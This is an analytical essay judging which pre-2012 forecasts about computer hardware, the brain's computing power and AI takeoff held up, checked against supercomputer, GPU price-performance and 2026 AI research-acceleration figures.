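# Which pre-2012 arguments about hardware and AI takeoff held up

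## The claims, their authors and how to judge them

Between the late 1980s and 2012, a small group of writers, including a roboticist, a philosopher, an economist and a novelist, used trends in computer hardware to forecast roughly when machines would match the human mind. Most also predicted how quickly machines would then surpass it. By December 2026, some of their dates had passed and others were only a few years away, so much of their reasoning can now be checked against events.

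The idea that machines could design ever better machines is older than the hardware forecasts. I. J. Good (1962), a British statistician, imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Three years later Good named this process an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the explosion would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

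Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the claims about hardware. In the early 1970s he was trying to make computers see and found them hopelessly slow. This contradicted the prevailing view in the field, he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). His adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing ("2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", McCarthy joked). Moravec concluded that AI needed vastly more computing power, and spent the next three decades estimating how much and when it would come.

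Others took up the argument in the 1990s. Vinge used the hardware trend to predict greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and called the event the Singularity. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the whole case, moving from chip speeds to the brain, then to software, and finally to superhuman minds. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend back to the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. He counted microchips as the fifth computing technology in that line and expected a sixth to take over when chips reached their limits. Meanwhile, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the Singularity Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson were arguing on a mailing list about how fast a self-improving machine could improve.

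In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk on what happens if software, not hardware, turns out to be the hard part, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*. The last work of the period, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, drew the arguments together shortly before neural networks trained on graphics chips came to dominate AI.

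### The chain of argument

These authors disagreed about a good deal, but most of them used, or argued against, some version of the same four premises:

1. Hardware keeps improving. The computing power that a fixed sum of money buys goes on doubling at a regular interval.
2. Hardware reaches the level of the brain. Computers come to perform as many operations per second as a human brain needs for its work.
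3. Human-level AI follows. Once that much power is available, people find the software to use it, and fairly soon.
4. AI then improves itself rapidly. Machines as able as their designers take over the design work, and progress speeds up.

Sandberg gave a shorter version with sample dates, in which cheap human-level processors arrive by 2040, human-level AI follows within thirty years, and an intelligence explosion therefore happens by 2070. He found the hardware step "pretty plausible" and the explosion moderately plausible. He noted that critics usually attacked the step from hardware to AI, because having good hardware does not mean knowing how to write good software.

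The first premise was usually called Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noted that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom pointed out that people who cited the law could mean quite different things by it. One ambiguity is the interval. Doubling every twelve months multiplies computing power by about 1,000 in a decade; every eighteen months, by about 100; every two years, by 32. The other ambiguity is what doubles. Moore counted components on a chip, but AI forecasters care about useful computing. Bostrom therefore restated the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, and Kurzweil also tracked speed per unit of cost. This measure is usually called price-performance.

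How large a computer anyone has depends on price-performance and on how much they spend. Bostrom set spending aside because he reasoned, from a $94 million US government machine, that even massive extra funding would add very little computing power in the short term. That was sensible for supercomputers in 1997, but it meant that his forecast depended almost entirely on better price-performance from chips.

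With a doubling time in hand, the step from the first premise to the second is a line of arithmetic. If today's computer performs C operations per second, the brain the equivalent of B, and computing power doubles every T years, then the wait is

T × log₂(B / C) years.

The formula explains why these authors didn't need to worry much about how little anyone knew about the brain. If B is too low by a factor of ten, the date comes only 3.3 doublings later, which matches the three to five years Bostrom allowed for such an error. An error in T matters more, because a doubling time twice as long makes the whole wait twice as long.

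A forecaster can move the date in the second premise by many years by choosing a different machine. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected the largest supercomputers to pass the brain within a decade. He thought nobody would waste one on imitating a person, so the date that mattered was when a machine costing about $1,000 could match the brain. In a published exchange on that paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the biggest one available to anyone in AI. If it was the typical one, he observed, the field could speed itself up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

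The second premise has a further gap, which is easier to see now than it was then. Estimates of the brain in operations per second describe the speed needed to run a mind, but not the total number of operations needed to produce one. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers *train* a network by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. When training ends, developers can fix the weights and *run* the network, which means putting in a question and computing an answer. Running compute is the number of operations needed for each answer.

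Moravec and Bostrom saw part of this in the 1990s. Moravec expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, to work through large sets of examples, and makers to then copy the results into many modest machines. Bostrom noted that one AI could copy another's weights and match its performance at once, without repeating the training. Neither estimated the computing needed for training separately when working out the date.

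Moravec offered the strongest support for the third premise, claiming that AI programs had improved at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. Vinge was more cautious, writing that devising the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", so self-aware machines might not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

The fourth premise is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is "hard" if it lasts hours to months and "soft" if it lasts years or decades. Vinge leaned towards hard, writing of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Yudkowsky made the simplest argument for that speed in a 1996 posting to the extropians mailing list. Suppose computing power doubles every two years because researchers need two years of thinking to double it. If the researchers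 are programs that run on the computers they design, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so computing power becomes infinite four years after the programs reach human level. Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had yet to show that hardware doubles every two *subjective* years. The second objection is the more serious one, because chip development also needs factories and experiments, which do not speed up when the designer does.

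Shulman and Sandberg then connected the third premise to the fourth. If human-level AI arrives when the largest computers can only just run it, there is no spare hardware for extra copies, and growth is at first limited by the supply of new computers. If the software arrives decades later, it can use a large stock of idle computing power (a hardware overhang), and takeoff can be sharp.

### Five verdicts and a tunnel

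Whether a forecast came true is too coarse a test for this kind of argument. In an invented example, a company forecasts in 1995 that a tunnel will open in 2010, because the speed of its drills doubles every five years. Several things can happen next.

| Verdict | Meaning | The tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The stated cause did the work, and the result came about when expected | Drills double in speed on schedule and the tunnel opens in 2010 |
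| Failure of timing | The causal story was right, but the result came earlier or later than stated | Drills improve more slowly than planned and the tunnel opens in 2019 |
| Failure of mechanism | The causal story was wrong, so no change of date would rescue it | Drills double on schedule, but carting away the rubble sets the pace and faster drills hardly help |
| Right date for the wrong reason | The result came about roughly when expected, through some other cause | Drills barely improve, the company buys eight times as many, and the tunnel opens in 2010 |
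| Not yet tested | The deadline or the necessary conditions have not arrived | It is 2006 and the crews are still digging |

People are tempted to blur the second and third verdicts, because anyone whose forecast has failed can claim that it was merely early. If that claim were always accepted, no forecast about AI could ever be judged wrong. A late result therefore counts as a failure of timing only where there is evidence that the named cause is producing it. In the tunnel example, that means checking whether the drills are digging the tunnel, as well as whether the deadline has passed.

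The fourth verdict matters for planning the next tunnel, even though the first opened on time. A company that credits its drills for the success of 2010 will promise a second tunnel on the same schedule, and will be badly wrong if it can no longer afford eight times the equipment.

Shulman and Sandberg predicted a sharp takeoff only if software comes late. If software comes early, that half of their claim remains untested, however gradual the takeoff is.

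Each of the five verdicts judges a premise, not a person. The conclusion depends on every premise, so its failure does not show which one was wrong. Four independent premises, each 80 per cent likely, give a conclusion that is only about 41 per cent likely, and a writer can be right about three of them and still be wrong about the conclusion. The authors also did not all accept the whole chain of premises. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) accepted that computers would reach the power of the brain and doubted that anyone would know how to program them by then, but still foresaw a sudden transition through "uploads", computer copies of scanned human brains. Yudkowsky argued from a recursive Moore's law in 1996, yet the Singularity Institute later suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that Moore's law would not solve. Bostrom explained in a 2008 postscript that the 1998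 paper had set out the case *for* superintelligence by 2033, and that the author's own probability, all things considered, was under 50 per cent. A single score for each author would average over these differences and show little about which kinds of reasoning worked.

### AI in December 2026

AI now does original research in at least some fields, and the premises have to be judged in that light. *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stated that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. In August the developer OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten major open problems in mathematics. According to company figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing at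 the prices of one of its existing models. The best evidence on the fourth premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, another leading developer, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and was 1.4 times when the data included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section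 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. These systems are strongest on work with answers that a judge can check, such as mathematics and benchmark tasks, and it is less clear how far the same speed-up extends to messier work.

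## How much computing power a human brain was thought to equal

The formula for the wait needs a value for B, the number of operations per second that would match a human brain. Nobody could measure B, so forecasters estimated it in one of two ways. Moravec took a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do and scaled up the computing power required to the whole brain. Bostrom counted the signals that pass between brain cells. Their 1998 estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

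### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and because robot vision programs already did something similar. A human retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million nerve fibres lead from it to the brain. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there. The retina gets through about ten images a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. That gives

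1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (a MIPS is a million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and arrived at 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons without simulating the individual cells.

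Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about one thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he had estimated for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the near-equal match supported the retina estimate.

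Deep Blue's match with Kasparov gives very little support to Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec had no independent measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. He got the figure of one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the very estimate he was checking. If his retina-based estimate had been ten times higher, the efficiency would have come out at one three-hundredth, which would have sounded plausible too. Moravec's own numbers allow almost any value, since he rated people's general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency below one part in 100 trillion. He conceded in *Power and Presence* (1998) that "hardly anyone else" could match Kasparov's one thirtieth, although other people's brains are much the same size. The result also depends on the efficiency of the chess program. If a better program played equally well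 at a tenth of the speed, Kasparov's calculated efficiency would fall tenfold even though his brain and his play were the same. At most, Deep Blue counts against estimates far below 3 million MIPS, and only if Kasparov had no better method of choosing moves than Deep Blue did.

### Counting signals at synapses

Bostrom multiplied four numbers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron has about 5,000 synapses (the junctions where it exchanges signals with other neurons), about 100 signals a second cross each synapse, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits of information:

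10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

Bostrom rounded his estimate of the bits transmitted in the brain each second to 10¹⁷ operations per second, in effect counting each bit as one operation. He treated this as an upper bound because many of the signals are duplicates, as large pools of neurons often have to fire together to be distinguishable from background noise. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower bound and attributed the thousandfold gap to this redundancy.

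Kurzweil's best-known figure, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, came from the same kind of sum. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, traces it to 100 trillion connections making 200 calculations a second each. In 2005 Kurzweil suggested 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for reproducing what the brain does, based on models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region involved in controlling movement. He allowed up to 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular personality.

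Bostrom's assumption of 100 signals a second is the weak point in his calculation. Carlsmith estimated that each synapse averages between 0.1 and 1 signal per second, thought 10 possible, and strongly doubted 100. At 1 signal per second, Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵, and at 0.1 it gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴, which is close to Moravec's figure. An overestimated firing rate can therefore explain most of the gap that Bostrom attributed to redundancy.

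Bostrom's rough upper limit also applied only to a crude simulation. In a 2005 postscript, he discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a small block of brain tissue in fine detail, including the channels that let charged particles in and out of each cell. Simulating a whole brain in that much detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, at least a hundred times his upper limit.

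### Three things the number could mean

The Blue Brain figure and Moravec's are so far apart partly because they measure different things. The computing power equal to a brain can mean the power needed to simulate the brain's neurons. It can also mean the power needed to reproduce the brain's function, so that each part gives the right outputs for its inputs, whatever goes on inside it. Or it can mean the power needed to run any program as able as a person, even if nothing in it resembles a brain.

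The cost of simulating neurons depends on how much detail the simulation includes. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail and costed most of them. Five show the spread:

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
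| Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. Their goal was to copy a particular person's brain without first understanding how it works, which is much more demanding than matching a person's abilities. Choosing one goal over the other can move a forecast by decades, because going from Moravec's 10¹⁴ to the metabolome's 10²⁵ takes about 37 doublings, or 55 years if computing power doubles every eighteen months.

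Bostrom's 10¹⁷ is an estimate for simulating the brain's neurons, while Moravec's 10¹⁴ is for reproducing their function. The hardware argument for AI requires only a program as able as a person, and the brain is a limited guide to how much computing power that would take. Carlsmith compares the brain to the only known bridge across a river. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough to build a bridge, but it doesn't show whether fewer would work.

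Estimating computing power by counting parts can give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith applies the synapse method to the V100, a graphics chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked, and assumed one operation per transistor per tick, would estimate that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Nobody knows whether synapses are the right parts to count in a brain, and counting the wrong parts could make the estimate too high or too low.

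### Objections to both methods

Sandberg objected to Moravec in 1998 that the retina may not represent the whole brain, because it is highly optimised for one specialised job and its tissue is different enough to make comparing volumes misleading. Sandberg preferred to count neurons. By Moravec's own numbers, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would cut the estimate from 10¹⁴ to 10¹². Moravec replied that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. He also thought that evolution had probably perfected the retina more than average brain tissue, because vision matters so much. Carlsmith tried scaling Moravec's starting figure by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got totals between 10¹² and 10¹⁵. Moravec's answer could therefore be a hundred times too high or ten times too low, depending on the choice of scale.

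The starting figure for the retina is less secure than the scaling. Besides detecting edges and movement, retinas adjust to changes in light, anticipate where a moving object will be, and signal when an expected flash fails to arrive. Since 2017 researchers have trained neural networks to predict the pulses that leave the retina. Carlsmith estimated that running such networks for a whole retina would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaled up, that estimate would put the brain at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second.

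Carlsmith gave these higher numbers little weight, with good reason. Predicting every pulse is a different task from getting useful information out of an image. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories can handle ten images a second with about 10¹⁰ operations per second. That is only ten times what Moravec allowed for the retina, and the network also recognises objects, which the retina does not.

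Another objection is that the estimates count different kinds of operations. Moravec counted computer instructions, Bostrom counted bits, and Carlsmith counts floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. In the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio of instructions to floating-point operations varies at least a hundredfold even among ordinary computers.

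The amount of computation needed to match a neuron is much more uncertain. Carlsmith compared several models of how a neuron decides to fire. A simple one needs 13 operations per millisecond per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ per second for all the brain's neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the electrical currents in a neuron, brings the total to about 10¹⁷. A neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate one detailed model neuron would bring it to 10²¹. Carlsmith thought that even 10¹⁷ was more than necessary, partly because simpler models had predicted real neurons fairly well, and partly because artificial neural networks do complex work with units that only add up weighted inputs and apply a simple rule to the total. The second reason is stronger now than in 2020, because AI systems made of such units have since begun to do original mathematics.

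The last objection is that engineers need not copy evolution's design. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts, grow from a small genome and work with slow, unreliable cells. Evolution could only modify existing designs, whereas an engineer can start afresh. Neurons also seem to duplicate one another's work. Experiments suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. An engineer with fast, reliable parts might therefore need far fewer operations than a count of synapses implies.

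But engineers may also do worse than evolution. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ for the hardest human tasks and raises it ten- to a hundredfold because the brain is known to be highly efficient. It allows for a further hundredfold error in either direction. Both adjustments are reasonable. Which one is right depends on how good the programs turn out to be, and that can't be learned from neuroscience.

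### Later estimates and the cost of running today's models

Carlsmith's own range assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second were enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ were needed. One argument against very high numbers is that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that 20 watts is enough for at most about 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but he thought it unlikely that the true requirement exceeded this limit.

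Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, reached a similar figure using evidence from working AI systems. He compared the computing power neural networks need to recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text with the share of the brain that does comparable work. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of such estimates, cites his conclusion that machines running at about 10¹⁵ operations per second exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

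Newer work has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a hundredfold spread, as a deliberately rough estimate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher figures, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. Because it models the brain's own machinery, these figures are weak evidence of the least computing power a program would need to do the same work. The 1998 figures have held up surprisingly well. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is inside Carlsmith's range, and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ is at the top of it.

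Large language models now offer a check that doesn't depend on neuroscience. Such a model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard rule for its running compute, which *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) also uses, is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are essentially the network's weights. The factor of 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights count.

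Developers often keep the size of their best models secret, so the comparison has to cover a range of sizes. At 50 tokens a second, more than ten times the speed of ordinary speech, the rule gives:

| Weights used per token | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10¹³ |
| 1 trillion | 10¹⁴ |
| 10 trillion | 10¹⁵ |

Unless the leading models are far larger than this, a single copy runs on roughly the computing power Moravec expected, which is in the lower half of Carlsmith's range. This is evidence against the higher estimates of the computing power needed for the work these models do well, including research mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the whole brain, which also controls a body and keeps learning from a few examples at a time.

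Operations per second can also understate the computing a model needs, because it may write at great length, or run as many copies at once, before it solves a hard problem. Comparing the total operations used to finish a piece of work avoids this. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations in an eight-hour day. A model that uses a trillion weights per token would perform the same number over about 14 million tokens, or 1.4 million if Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second is right. A model that finishes a day's work in fewer tokens has used less computing than the person would have.

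Moravec's number looks about right for running a program as able as a person on the tasks that models have mastered, although his reasoning was shaky and the chess check added almost no support. But all of these figures, from 1998 to 2026, leave out training, which can take far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

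## Whether computers improved as extrapolated

Forecasts of when computers would match the brain depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power and on how fast computers were improving. In 1998 Moravec thought the pace was quickening. Computing capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and, it seemed, every 12 months by the late 1990s. The power available to a typical AI program had risen from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 MIPS in 1998. Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the brain's capacity, before 2030.

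Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings (log₂ 200,000). The table shows when computers would reach that target, and one a thousand times higher, at three doubling times.

| Doubling time | 100 million MIPS | A thousand times more |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2039 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2053 |

A thousandfold error in the target changes the number of doublings needed by only ten, whereas a doubling time of two years instead of one delays reaching even the lower target by more than 17 years. Moravec's deadline allowed for a slower pace. Yearly doubling would have reached his target in 2016, and doubling every 1.8 years is enough to reach it by 2030.

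Bostrom applied the same arithmetic to the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He expected the best machines to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. The earlier dates assume that computing power doubles every 12 months, and the later dates assume every 18 months. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to use such machines. He also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive value beyond about 2012.

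### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil expected the doubling time to go on shrinking. He set out the mathematics in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). It begins with two quantities: V, the computing speed that a unit of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. More knowledge gives better computers, and better computers help people to learn more:

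V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to how much there already is, which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

Kurzweil then added N, the resources the world devotes to computing, which also grow exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). If knowledge grows in proportion to both N and V, the equation becomes

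dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

and its solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)].

This has one exponential inside another, hence "double exponential". The growth rate itself rises every year.

The appendix gives no measured values for these constants. Its dates come from a separate curve, which Kurzweil fitted to the calculating machines and computers of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

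log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

For 1900 this gives −5, or one calculation every 28 hours. It gives 9.4 for 2000 and 16 for 2023, the year Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for the brain. The doubling time on the curve falls from about 14 months in 2000 to under 11 months in 2026.

The derivation depends on its second equation, which assumes that learning depends only on computing power. Chip designers also need new materials, new factories and time to test them. A good fit to past data couldn't show whether these needs would later hold down the growth rate.

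### The largest machines arrived on time

Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were right. TOP500 ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. In June 2005, TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ operations per second. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had passed 10¹⁷ when TOP500 (2018) ranked it first. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has led the list since June 2026 and, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), kept first place in November.

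| Date | Machine | Operations per second | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | Bostrom's starting point | 1.5 × 10¹² | |
| June 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 years |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 years |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 years |

The last column shows a clear slowdown, whereas Kurzweil's curve requires acceleration. There were also small shortfalls earlier. In 2000 Bostrom reported that IBM expected a machine of over 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005. The November 2005 TOP500 list has Blue Gene/L at 2.8 × 10¹⁴, little more than a quarter of that.

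Bostrom allowed an extra decade for AI researchers to get this much computing power, which was also about right. By 2017 they could buy a single graphics chip, the V100, that performed 10¹⁴ operations per second, though on less precise numbers than the supercomputer ranking requires.

### Clock speeds stalled and chips went parallel

The trend continued despite a change in how computers got faster. A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. Through the 1990s, clocks sped up with each generation of chips. In the mid-2000s they levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz (billion steps per second), and they have risen only modestly since.

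Heat was the reason. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), V is now the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its former length and width, so that twice as many fit on a chip. The capacitance also falls to about 0.7 of what it was. If they can lower the voltage by the same proportion, they can run the clock 1.4 times as fast, and each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, the power it did before. Twice as many transistors at half the power each leave the chip no hotter.

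Under Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM, engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, which for about three decades let them raise clock speeds with almost no increase in heat. This ended because transistors don't switch fully off at very low voltages, so current leaks through them even when they are idle. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, a smaller transistor with a faster clock used as much power as the one it replaced. Each generation put twice as many transistors on a chip, so the heat would have doubled each time.

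Chip makers therefore held clock speeds roughly steady and used the extra transistors to add more cores, or processors that work in parallel. LineShine's chips have 304 cores each and run at only 1.55 gigahertz, according to TOP500 (2026). The whole machine has 13.8 million cores and performs about 1.4 billion operations per clock cycle.

Many programs would gain little from such a machine because each of their steps needs the result of the one before, but neural networks suit it very well. Most of their work is multiplying long lists of inputs by long lists of weights, and a computer can do most of those multiplications at the same time. Bostrom expected something like this in 1998, writing that large numbers of moderately fast processors would be enough for brain-like computation. In 2000 he added that the speed of individual processors might fall behind the computing power a fixed budget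 buys. The stall in processor speed weakened the idea of a single mind running at enormous speed far more than it weakened Bostrom's argument.

### What $1,000 buys

Graphics chips, or GPUs, took over the trend in price-performance. Companies first designed them to draw images for games, which also means doing many similar calculations at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined 102 chips that Nvidia, the dominant maker, released for data centres between the mid-2000s and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each characteristic:

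| Characteristic | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 1.4 years |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 1.7 years |
| Speed with 64-bit numbers | 2.1 to 3.8 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3 to 3.4 years |
| Price at launch | 5.0 years |

Because prices rose as well, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year, which is a doubling about every two years.

Much of the improvement came from specialisation, as the differences between the first three rows show. On the most precise arithmetic, Nvidia's best chips have become slower since 2022. A 16-bit number is precise to only about three decimal digits, which is too coarse for many scientific simulations but good enough for most of the work of a neural network. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and in 2017 it added units that multiply small grids of numbers, doing 64 multiplications and additions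 per tick. Together these changes made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. A manufacturer can't repeat such gains indefinitely. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then 4 usually doubles the speed each time, but precision can't be cut much further.

Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much money people spent on it, which comes closer to measuring what buyers actually got. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, computing power per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Nearly all the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Older estimates of the doubling time that Epoch AI collected ranged from 2.3 to 4.4 years. None of these estimates is as short as the one-year doubling time of the late 1990s, or shorter.

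At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. At that rate, $1,000 bought the equivalent of about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The true figure for 16-bit work is somewhat lower, because Nvidia's newest chips score best on 4-bit numbers, but it is still close to the 10¹⁴ Moravec predicted, four years before his deadline. Kurzweil's curve passed 9 × 10¹³ in 2016 and gives about 10¹⁷ for the end of 2025, which is more than a thousand times too high.

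Moravec's forecast was about home computers, however, and someone with $1,000 cannot buy a data-centre chip that sells for $26,000. The Epoch AI figure also leaves out the rest of the computer. Households buy graphics cards, which became more expensive in 2026. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reported that a card launched at $999 had doubled in price by October, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen 35 per cent in three months. As a result, $1,000 bought a home user less computing in late 2026 than it had a few months before.

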